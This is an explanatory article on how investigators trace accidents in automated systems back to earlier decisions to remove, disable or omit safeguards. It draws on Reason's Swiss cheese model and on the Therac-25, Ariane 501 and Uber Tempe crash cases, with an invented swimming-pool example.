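# Tracing accidents back to design-time decisions to remove safeguards

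## What does it mean to trace an accident to a removed safeguard?

A safeguard is any technical, human or procedural check meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include automatic brakes, a second signature on a payment, and a test that a product must pass before sale. When an automated system does harm, investigators usually begin with the last thing that went wrong, such as an operator's mistake or a software fault. Tracing the accident to a removed safeguard means going further back, to when someone removed, disabled or left out the check that would have stopped the mistake or fault from hurting anyone. For example, Uber disabled a test car's factory-fitted automatic braking before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

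A design-time decision is a choice about how to build, configure, test or staff a system, made before the operation in which the harm occurs. The broader term "upstream decision" also covers management decisions made earlier in the causal chain, such as a refusal to refit machines already in use. Tracing an accident to such a decision means claiming that the decision was one of several necessary causes. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason argued that disasters in well-defended systems need many causes at once, none of which would be enough alone.

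### Layers of defence

Reason also supplied most of the vocabulary. In *Human error* (2000), he described hazardous systems as having many layers of defence. Engineers build some layers, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, and Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

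The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is the error or fault that immediately precedes the harm. Reason meant the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system, but in an automated system it may also be a software fault. A latent condition is a weakness created earlier that does no harm until an active failure combines with it. Designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers create latent conditions, which can lie dormant for years. Reason added that the decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be". Dropping a check can be reasonable given the information available and still allow an accident, so tracing an accident to that decision does not by itself show that whoever made it was at fault.

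Some early evidence for looking beyond operators' actions comes from nuclear power. Reason cited an industry analysis of 180 events from 1983 and 1984, in which analysts identified 387 root causes. By his reckoning, only about 8% of these causes began with operators. By contrast, Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, noted that accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. These figures need not conflict, because a reviewer who looks for human error anywhere in the chain of events will nearly always find it, whereas the nuclear analysts asked where each cause began.

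The Swiss cheese image fits deliberate removal less well. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. The holes in the image open by chance, but a company that removes a check takes out a whole slice, and that check is missing on every run until somebody puts it back.

### Five ways for a check to be missing

A metal press might have a gate that must be shut before the press can close. The gate is an interlock, a device or rule that makes a dangerous action impossible unless a set condition is met. A worker might end up working at the press without its full protection in five ways.

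| The check was | On the press | Evidence from the organisation's own history |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The owner unbolts the gate | Old drawings, purchase records, empty bolt holes |
| Disabled | The gate stays, but a fitter bypasses its switch | The bypass itself, a maintenance log |
| Weakened | The press now closes with the gate slightly open | The old and new settings |
| Not carried over | The maker leaves the gate off its next model | The earlier model |
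| Never built | No press from this maker ever had a gate | None |

If somebody removed, disabled, weakened or failed to carry over a check, the organisation once had it. The old drawing or earlier model shows that the check was feasible and that someone thought it worth having, and an investigator can compare the design before and after the change. If the check never existed, the investigator needs other evidence that it was missing and not merely imaginable, such as an industry standard, a rival's product, or a letter in which a customer asked for it. This case is harder to make, because almost any accident will suggest some device that would have prevented it.

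The categories can overlap. A company that replaces a mechanical lock with a program has removed one safeguard and added another. Whether protection has become weaker depends on how well the program does the lock's job.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a system has three checks, each of which misses 10% of faults. If the checks fail independently, so that a fault that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. With one check removed, the share is 1 in 100. In a system that produces 100 faults a year, the removal raises the rate of harmful events from one a decade to one a year, on average. A manager who watched the system for six months after the removal could easily see no harmful events.

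Real checks often share a weakness, for instance because they all rely on the same sensor. Suppose that 1% of faults defeat every check, and that the checks work as before on the other 99%. Three checks then let through 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1% of faults, and two let through 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2.0%. Removing one check now multiplies the rate by about 1.8, compared with ten when the checks shared no weakness.

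The shared weakness doesn't excuse the removal, because the number of extra faults that get through is almost the same, about 9 in every 1,000. But it does change what an investigator can conclude afterwards. If the checks are independent, the missing one would have caught nine in ten of the faults that got past the other two. With the shared weakness, it would have caught only about 45% of them. An investigator who has proved that a check was missing therefore still needs evidence that it would have helped.

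### Four questions to put to every case

An investigator who suspects a removed safeguard has four things to establish:

1. **What check existed?** The answer also settles which of the five cases applies.
2. **Who dropped it, and for what stated reason?** The stated reason may be incomplete, and sometimes nobody wrote one down.
3. **Would it have prevented the harm?** An attempt to establish this is a counterfactual test.
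4. **Was the danger known at the time?** The evidence has to date from before the accident, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known.

Two much-studied failures show how different the answers can be.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

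The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the equipment in the beam's path absorbs so much of it. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each treatment, and if the strong beam comes on without the X-ray equipment in front of it, the patient receives a huge dose. AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. For the Therac-25, AECL kept some interlocks but relied largely on software and decided not to carry over much of the older machine's independent hardware protection.

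AECL's reason is uncertain. Leveson and Turner could not get details of how the company managed its software development. They remarked that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense, or were putting more faith in software, but they were describing the industry, not reporting AECL's own explanation.

The reason for another change is much clearer. Operators first set some of the treatment values by hand in the treatment room and then typed them again at the console, where the computer compared the two sets. They complained that this took too long, so before the first machine went into a hospital, AECL changed the software to let them copy the treatment-room values by pressing the return key. A copied value always matches, so the comparison became a weaker check on the operator.

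Both decisions contributed to an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up to correct it, and pressed return through the remaining entries. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time, leaving a mix of X-ray and electron settings. The console showed "Malfunction 54", a code that the manual did not explain, and a dose that looked too low. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had after many harmless stops. The patient died of complications five months later. The same sequence of events happened again in April, and the second patient died within three weeks.

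The Therac-20 allows an unusually good counterfactual test for these two deaths because it contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it. He traced the trips to odd editing sequences and then to the bug. The hardware circuits had kept the beam from turning on. The comparison is weaker evidence about the other overdoses, because nobody investigated the first one carefully and AECL could not reproduce the switch failure that it blamed for the second.

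Whether AECL knew of the danger depends on the date. In a safety analysis of March 1983, the company excluded programming errors because, it said, testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. This looks like misplaced confidence rather than a risk AECL knowingly took. By the time of the Tyler accidents, AECL had much less excuse. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant to the clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked AECL for such a device that November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL still had not fitted one when the Tyler patients received their overdoses.

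The failure to act on those requests was a separate upstream decision, and it is harder to defend than the original design. But it is weaker evidence that the accidents could have been prevented, because a position sensor alone might not have stopped the Tyler overdoses, which involved a mismatch between the settings of different parts of the machine.

In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written after thirty years, Leveson observed that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup can share a weakness with the program it is meant to check.

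### Ariane 5 flight 501

A weakness shared by both guidance units destroyed the first Ariane 5, an uncrewed European rocket, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units, one active and one on standby, had identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, both tried to convert a number into a 16-bit format, but the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, so the standby unit stopped and the active one followed within a tenth of a second. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

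Programmers can protect a conversion with code that handles an overflow. The project team had analysed the software and found seven variables at risk. It protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that later overflowed, a value related to horizontal velocity. The check for that variable was never built, but the team's protection of four others is evidence that it knew of the hazard and how to guard against it. A missing check usually lacks such evidence from the organisation's own history.

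The Board was told that the team did not protect every conversion because it had set a target of 80% for the processor's maximum workload. The team left these three unprotected because it believed that they were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. The Board found no reference to the justification in the source code, and it concluded that the volume of project documents had obscured the assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately.

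The assumption was true on Ariane 4, the previous rocket, but horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement for restarting an interrupted countdown, a feature that launch teams had used once, in 1989. Engineers reused the software without the conditions that had made it safe. Leveson and Turner had likewise concluded from the Therac-25 three years earlier that safety depends on the system in which software runs, so a program that is safe in one system may not be safe in another. They also recommended that engineers record the reasons for design decisions, so that later changes do not accidentally undo those decisions.

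The project removed another safeguard at the planning stage. Engineers had originally decided to include the real guidance units in full-flight simulations, but in 1992 they switched to software models. They argued that the units had already passed qualification separately, that the test electronics could not reproduce the units' precision, that only a model could simulate failures, and that the simulator ran on a slower cycle than the units. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still saw a "definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated such critical equipment.

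The Board found that a full simulation with the real units *could* have detected the failure, and that a ground test of a single unit, fed with signals based on Ariane 5's predicted flight, *would* have exposed it. Nobody ran the ground test, mainly because the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events.

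The team knew that an overflow was possible in principle, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had compared the unprotected variables with trajectory data, which the project had and used in its other simulations. AECL's knowledge in early 1986 was different, because outsiders had already asked for an extra check after a patient was injured.

Ariane is also the extreme case for calculating how much protection layered safeguards give, because the standby unit gave none against a design error present in both units. It was there to cover random hardware failures, the only kind of failure that, in the Board's view, the programme's culture addressed.

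### Why checks erode under pressure

Processor load, operators' time and the difficulty of a realistic test are ordinary reasons for omitting a check. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel treats them as instances of a general rule, the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009) reprints a passage from his book in which he writes that people can rarely be efficient and thorough at once. He says they become less thorough to meet high demands for productivity and less efficient to meet high demands for safety.

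Reason gave grounds for expecting organizations to favor production over safety more often than the reverse, an asymmetry missing from that description. Spending on production brings fairly certain results and quick, clear feedback. When organizations spend on safety, they are trying to prevent accidents that might not have happened anyway, and the feedback may become compelling only after a major accident.

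An organisation can also lose a check while appearing to keep it. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that preceded the loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Engineers had known for years that hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, and that foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle. The warnings were hard to read at the time because a flight with damage might be followed by one with less or none, which suggested the problem was under control, and damage that recurred often came to look normal. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the flaw was acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. NASA continued its formal review before each launch, but the senior reviewers depended on the project teams' own analyses and ratified them. In the terms used above, NASA weakened a check without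 ever making a single decision to do so.

Rasmussen described the same movement across whole organisations. He pictured work as bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Management pushes away from the first and staff push away from the second, so work drifts towards the third. Layered defences hide the drift, because breaching one layer has no immediate visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. People responsible for ship design, harbour design, passenger numbers and timetables had each economised in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect. Rasmussen argued that such accidents are not coincidences of independent failures. If he is right, the hopeful figure of 1 in 1,000 is also unrealistic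 because the same budget pressure weakens every layer at the same time. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift, which shows that the theory is coherent but not how often real organisations behave this way.

Rasmussen wrote that if an extra safety measure had blocked one "root cause", another cause would very likely have released the accident at another time. This is an objection to tracing an accident to any single decision, and it is strongest where an organisation has worn down many defences together, as at Zeebrugge. It is weaker for the Therac-25, because the same bug occurred repeatedly on the Therac-20 in Chicago and that machine's protective circuits stopped it every time.

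## How do investigators get from an accident to the decision behind it?

Few investigators have a comparison as useful as the Therac-20, an older machine that had the same bug but still had its protective circuits. Most have to reconstruct the decision from records and interviews. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives employers four steps: gather the information, analyse it, identify measures to control the risk, and carry out an action plan. Investigators look for the design decision in the first two steps, and an invented accident shows how.

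A public swimming pool adds chlorine to its water automatically. One morning, dirt on a sensor makes the chlorine reading too low, so the control program keeps the chlorine pump running, and several swimmers end up in hospital. An attendant should have tested the water by hand before the pool opened but did not.

### From the timeline to the decision

The investigators first build a timeline, noting the source for each entry. The timeline shows that the reading starts to fall at 5:00, the pump runs without a break from 5:40, the pool opens at 8:00, and the first swimmer complains at 8:25. They then extend the timeline back to when the system was new and add every change to its equipment, settings and staffing. A timeline that began on the morning of the accident would leave out any decision made the year before.

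Next they list the barriers that should have kept a dirty sensor from hurting anyone. One was the attendant's hand test. Another was a second sensor, with a program that stopped the pump whenever the two readings disagreed. A third would have been an hourly limit on how much chlorine the pump could deliver, but this model never had one.

Investigators ask why each barrier did not work. The attendant was alone on the early shift and running late. The second sensor was still recording, but the maintenance log shows that a contractor's engineer switched off the comparison eighteen months earlier because of "false alarms".

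The log entry gives a name, a date and a stated reason, but the investigators still have to find out who approved the change, who knew about it and what else they considered. In emails from that month, the pool's operator complains about closures, because under its contract the town council cut its fee for every hour the pool was shut. The engineer says in an interview that the plan was to replace the second sensor and switch the comparison back on. The investigators can check this against purchase orders from the time. Such records are usually better evidence of what people intended than what they recall after the accident, when everyone knows the result and some have reason to fear blame.

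The equivalent records are different for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. It recommends that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request, since public incident reports rarely include it.

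The last step is a counterfactual test of whether the removed check would have prevented the accident. Because the second sensor kept recording, the investigators can feed both sets of readings into the original comparison program. It stops the pump at 5:50, more than two hours before opening. But when they run the program on the previous eighteen months of readings, it also makes 60 false stops. After that many, an attendant might have restarted the pump without looking, much as the Therac-25 operator pressed the key to proceed. The test therefore has to cover what people would have done with the check in place, as well as whether it would have worked.

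Without such recordings, investigators may turn to simulation. They first need to reproduce the accident as it happened, because a model that cannot do that is a poor guide to what would have happened with the missing check in place. They then restore the check, change nothing else, and repeat the run with different values for whatever they are unsure of. The investigation of the Tempe crash included simulations of this general kind. If the check prevents the harm under nearly every plausible assumption, investigators can be fairly confident that it would have prevented the harm in the real accident. If it does so only under a few, they have shown that it might have helped.

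### What a simple chain of causes misses

The pool accident can be summarised as a chain of events: dirty sensor, low reading, too much chlorine, missed hand test, injured swimmers. Leveson has presented a ferry disaster the same way, with a deckhand who overslept and did not close the doors, a bosun who did not check them, and a captain in a hurry to leave. Such a chain can be accurate but leave out the ship designers and timetable planners who appear in Rasmussen's account of Zeebrugge. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls the belief in a single root cause "root cause seduction". According to these lecture notes, the belief gives an illusion of control and leads organisations to fix symptoms and then have the same accident again.

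AcciMap, a method that Rasmussen developed with Inge Svedung, spreads the causes over several levels of society and joins them with arrows. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, describe the six levels that analysts typically use. For the pool, they might contain the following:

| Level | Entries for the pool |
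|---|---|
| Government policy and budgets | Ministers cut grants to town councils |
| Regulators and associations | Inspectors read paper records but do not check control settings |
| Local government and company management | The council's contract cuts the operator's fee for each hour of closure |
| Technical and operational management | The engineer switches off the comparison; the manager puts one attendant on the early shift |
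| Physical processes and people's actions | The pump overdoses the water; the attendant skips the hand test |
| Equipment and surroundings | Dirt covers the sensor |

The contract contributed to the overdose in two ways. To avoid closures, the operator pressed the engineer to stop the false alarms, and to make up for lost fees, it spent less on staff. The contract therefore weakened both the comparison and the hand test, which had looked like independent checks. An investigator who followed a single chain of causes back from the overdose could find the engineer's decision and never connect it with the staffing.

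In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when the people and devices controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits. Investigators use CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) to apply the model to a past accident. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They then look for limits that nobody enforced properly, control actions that someone carried out badly, and feedback that was wrong or missing.

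At the pool, the limit is a safe level of chlorine. The manager's main feedback was a monthly count of alarms. When the engineer switched off the comparison, the count fell from about three a month to zero, and the manager concluded that the sensors were now working. Switching off the comparison had also removed the manager's best sign that something was wrong, which helps explain why nobody restored it for eighteen months. An analyst could add this to an AcciMap, but AcciMap has no standard list of failures to prompt them to look for it, whereas an analyst using CAST examines the feedback to every controller.

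There is a little evidence on how the methods compare. Porter, Dabkowski and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies applied in serious injury or fatality events*, summarise a study in which researchers applied AcciMap, STAMP and a third method to the 2012 pipe rupture at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The researchers judged STAMP the most comprehensive and the most useful for generating recommendations. The comparison covers only one accident, and a method that is more useful for generating recommendations does not necessarily identify causes more accurately.

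### Where an inquiry stops

The pool's contract and the cuts to the council's grant had causes too. HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap*, a guide for investigators, points out that any causal chain could in theory go back to the big bang. Every inquiry therefore has a stop rule for how far back to trace causes, even if nobody writes it down.

An investigation's mandate sometimes determines where it stops. If the council appoints an inquiry into the operator's conduct, the inquiry may never examine the council's own contract. Missing evidence can also stop an investigation. If the contractor had deleted its old emails, investigators could not have traced the accident past the log entry. Investigators can also stop because their model of accidents limits what they count as a cause.

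H. W. Heinrich, an influential early writer on industrial safety, gave investigators an explicit stop rule. He advised them to stop at the "first proximate and most easily prevented cause" (Manuele, 2011). At the pool, this rule would probably have ended the inquiry with the attendant. Heinrich also attributed 88% of industrial accidents to people's unsafe acts, 10% to unsafe conditions and 2% to unpreventable causes, but the 88% may reflect his rule as much as the accidents. Rasmussen noticed that analysts tend to follow a similar, less explicit rule, stopping when they reach a familiar cause with a known remedy.

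Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight investigation manuals and found that all of them used "complex linear" models, a type that includes the Swiss cheese model. They concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that these causes typically become the specific problems to fix.

In 16 AcciMap studies, Hulme and colleagues found an average of 13.4 factors at the level of physical processes and people's actions and 3.2 at the level of government policy. They cautioned that the difference may come from the information available to analysts, so it does not establish that most causes lie near the accident. In *The big picture on accident causation* (2020), Salmon, Hulme and colleagues combined 23 AcciMap analyses and sorted their 5,587 contributory factors into 79 types. They found that types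 of factors that earlier work had associated only with front-line operators were common at several levels.

In *Road Collision Investigation Project* (Stanton, 2022), specially trained investigators deliberately looked for higher-level factors in 37 road crashes in England, using eight levels that included national and international influences. They identified 1,656 factors, almost 60% of them above the two lowest levels, which cover driving, equipment and road environment. But 593 of the 1,656 protected people, and of the 1,063 that contributed to the crashes, 543 (51%) were at the two lowest levels. Stanton also acknowledged that the influence of remoter factors is far harder to prove definitively. Including more high-level factors may make an analysis more complete, but the evidence for them is usually weaker.

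HSE sorted causes by when they arose. Its booklet on failures of industrial control systems, *Out of control* (HSE, 2003), covers 34 incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) reports that the booklet analyses 12 of them in detail and summarises the other 22. The breakdown by primary cause appears in a trade report, *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*:

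| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification and design together make up the roughly 60% in the headline. The pool's disabled comparison would fall under changes after commissioning, while the missing cap on chlorine would fall under specification or design. The figures are a reason to look at decisions made before a system enters service, but they don't measure the share of accidents caused by missing safeguards, because a specification can be wrong in many other ways. They are also old, since HSE left the analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition.

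### Who investigates, and with what powers

An investigator's powers affect how far the search can go. The arrangements vary between countries, but the usual differences are these:

| Investigator | Access to evidence | Main question | Where the inquiry tends to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport safety board | Legal power to obtain records and testimony | How can we prevent another accident? | Safety recommendations |
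| Royal commission | Legal power to summon witnesses and documents, often in public | Whatever the government's terms of reference ask | The edge of those terms |
| Market regulator | Legal power to demand records and testimony | Did a firm or person break the rules? | Enough evidence to prove or settle a case |
| Company writing its own post-mortem | Its own staff, systems and records | Whatever the company chooses | What managers are willing to examine and publish |
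| Reviewers whom the company invites | What the company agrees to show them | What the two sides agree | The limits of that agreement |

Investigators most need the power to compel evidence when a company doesn't want to show why it dropped a check. But a safety board also depends on people talking freely. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence, yet it does not assign blame or impose penalties, and US law keeps its conclusions about cause out of damages suits. A market regulator can impose penalties, so the people it questions have more reason to be guarded. It may also not need to learn why a firm dropped a check if the missing check is enough to prove a breach.

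A company's engineers may understand the system better than any outsider, and they can start work within hours. But the managers who commission the post-mortem may have made the decision under investigation. Invited reviewers have some independence, but they cannot insist on seeing a document and may not know it exists.

The type of body that investigates an accident does not determine how far up the hierarchy the inquiry goes. Among the AcciMaps that Hulme and colleagues reviewed, one based mainly on Britain's public inquiry into BSE, or "mad cow disease", has 23 of its 46 factors at the levels of government and regulators. One based on a British rail investigators' report about the Grayrigg train derailment has only 1 of its 56 factors there. That difference may reflect the bodies' mandates, but a map based on a British marine investigators' report has 7 of 31 factors at those levels, a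 slightly larger share than the 14 of 71 in a map based on the royal commission on Australia's Black Saturday bushfires. The counts may also vary because the accidents differ and different analysts drew the maps.

### The problem of hindsight

Once investigators know that swimmers were hurt, the engineer's log entry looks like an obvious warning. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes such judgements. He gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had happened. People who were told an outcome generally rated it as more probable than people who were told nothing did. The effect persisted when he asked them to answer as they would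 have without knowing the result.

Hindsight can also make an ordinary compromise look like negligence. The Chemical Engineer's *The Imperfections of Accident Analysis* uses Hollnagel's efficiency–thoroughness trade-off to argue that people expect others to have been thorough whenever efficiency later proves to have been the wrong choice. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that experts may also explain even a surprising accident, in hindsight, in a way that fits what they already believed.

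The best reply to a charge of hindsight is a warning that someone wrote down before the harm. The requests to AECL for a device to verify the Therac-25's turntable came before the Tyler overdoses, so knowledge of those deaths can't have prompted them. But investigators who search only for warnings about the hazard that caused the accident won't see what else the manager was being warned about. To judge how clearly the relevant warning stood out, they also need to know how many others the manager received that year and how many of those came to nothing. They could also give a batch of old change requests, including the one to remove the safeguard, to engineers who haven't heard about the accident and ask which look dangerous.

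Hindsight biases the counterfactual test much less than it biases judgments about whether people knew of the danger and whether they were at fault. The comparison program stops the pump at 5:50 whatever the investigators believe about the engineer, although their choice of assumptions can still bias a simulation.

### Removed checks that led to no accident

Investigators study accidents, so they seldom hear about the pools where an engineer switched off the same comparison and no accident followed. Without knowing about those pools, they cannot tell how dangerous the decision usually is.

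Suppose 1,000 pools have ten accidents, six of them at pools where someone has disabled the comparison. If it is disabled at 200 pools, the accident rate there is 3% (6 in 200), six times the 0.5% (4 in 800) at the others. If it is disabled at 600 pools, the rate is 1% in both groups. The ten accident files would be identical in both cases, so they can't show which is true. HSE's 34 incidents have the same limitation, because nobody counted the poor specifications and careless changes that did no harm.

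Near misses fill part of the gap because they include cases where a check worked. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, set out to examine both the contributory and protective factors in reports of serious aviation near misses. Such reports are still a selected group, since somebody has to notice and report the event. Another approach, which *Accident investigation* attributes to some safety specialists, is to study daily routine instead of accidents. In the pool case, that would mean auditing control settings at every site, including those with clean records.

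The missing base rate seriously weakens general claims about how often removed safeguards cause harm. It matters less for a single accident, where a replay or a good simulation can show whether the check would have made a difference. It matters again in judging whether the engineer took an unreasonable risk. The replay of the pool's own readings shows that the comparison would have stopped the pump needlessly 60 times in eighteen months, but only records from other pools could show how often a dirty sensor leads to a dangerous dose.

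## What was found behind crashes of automated cars and aircraft?

When an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, its computers logged what the sensors detected and how the software interpreted it, and a camera filmed the operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) combined these recordings with company records and interviews in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

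### What the Uber car detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped with its own experimental driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night with one operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

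| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
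| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system starts a one-second pause in braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The pause ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman crossing the road, it discarded its record of where she had been. So although she was walking steadily across, it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along a lane. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only after tracking that person continuously as a pedestrian.

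The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

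The inquiry would have ended there under Heinrich's rule of stopping at the nearest easily prevented cause. But the NTSB also listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to counter their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### The braking that Uber switched off

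Volvo had built the car with a system that warned of collisions and braked automatically for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's driving system was in control, an arrangement Volvo had made possible. Both companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

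These were real engineering problems, but Uber solved them after the crash. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking command should take priority. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, both systems were running together. Uber could therefore have kept Volvo's braking, though this would have taken extra work and probably caused some delay.

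Volvo simulated the crash with the braking system switched on to test whether it would have prevented the collision. Since nobody knew exactly how Herzberg had moved, Volvo varied her walking speed and the angle of her path to make 20 versions. The simulated car braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, with no help from the driver. It avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

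Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It also rated the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the braking would have begun. But an independent track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the result. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented or mitigated the crash. Together, the simulation and the track test support a somewhat stronger conclusion, that Herzberg would probably have escaped or been hit at a much lower speed.

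### The one-second pause

Uber's own system could brake for an obstacle, but Uber had restricted it. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than a set rate. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. Uber called this delay "action suppression". The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

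Uber said it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that occurred in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, although rear-end collisions have many other causes.

After the pause, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

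Removing the pause alone would have changed little in Tempe. The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Without the pause, it would have sounded the alert a second earlier and then slowed gently. The rule against braking merely to reduce the force of a crash and the limit on how quickly braking could build up made more difference. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the hardest braking Uber allowed would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph if it had taken full effect at once, or to roughly 30 to 35 mph with the limit on build-up still in force.

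After the crash, Uber dropped both the pause and the rule, and let braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Uber also changed the software to keep a record of an object's earlier positions and to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a software version from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. That version included several changes, so the simulation cannot show how much each one mattered.

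### The second operator and the missing safety plan

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other sat beside them and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it increase the number of test vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' self-driving affiliate Cruise, used two people.

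No simulation can show what a second operator would have done. Their main job was to record events, so they might have been looking at the laptop when Herzberg stepped into the road. But the NTSB noted that a second operator could also detect hazards and remind the driver of their responsibilities. The driver's phone had been streaming for about 40 minutes, which seems much less likely to have happened with a colleague in the next seat.

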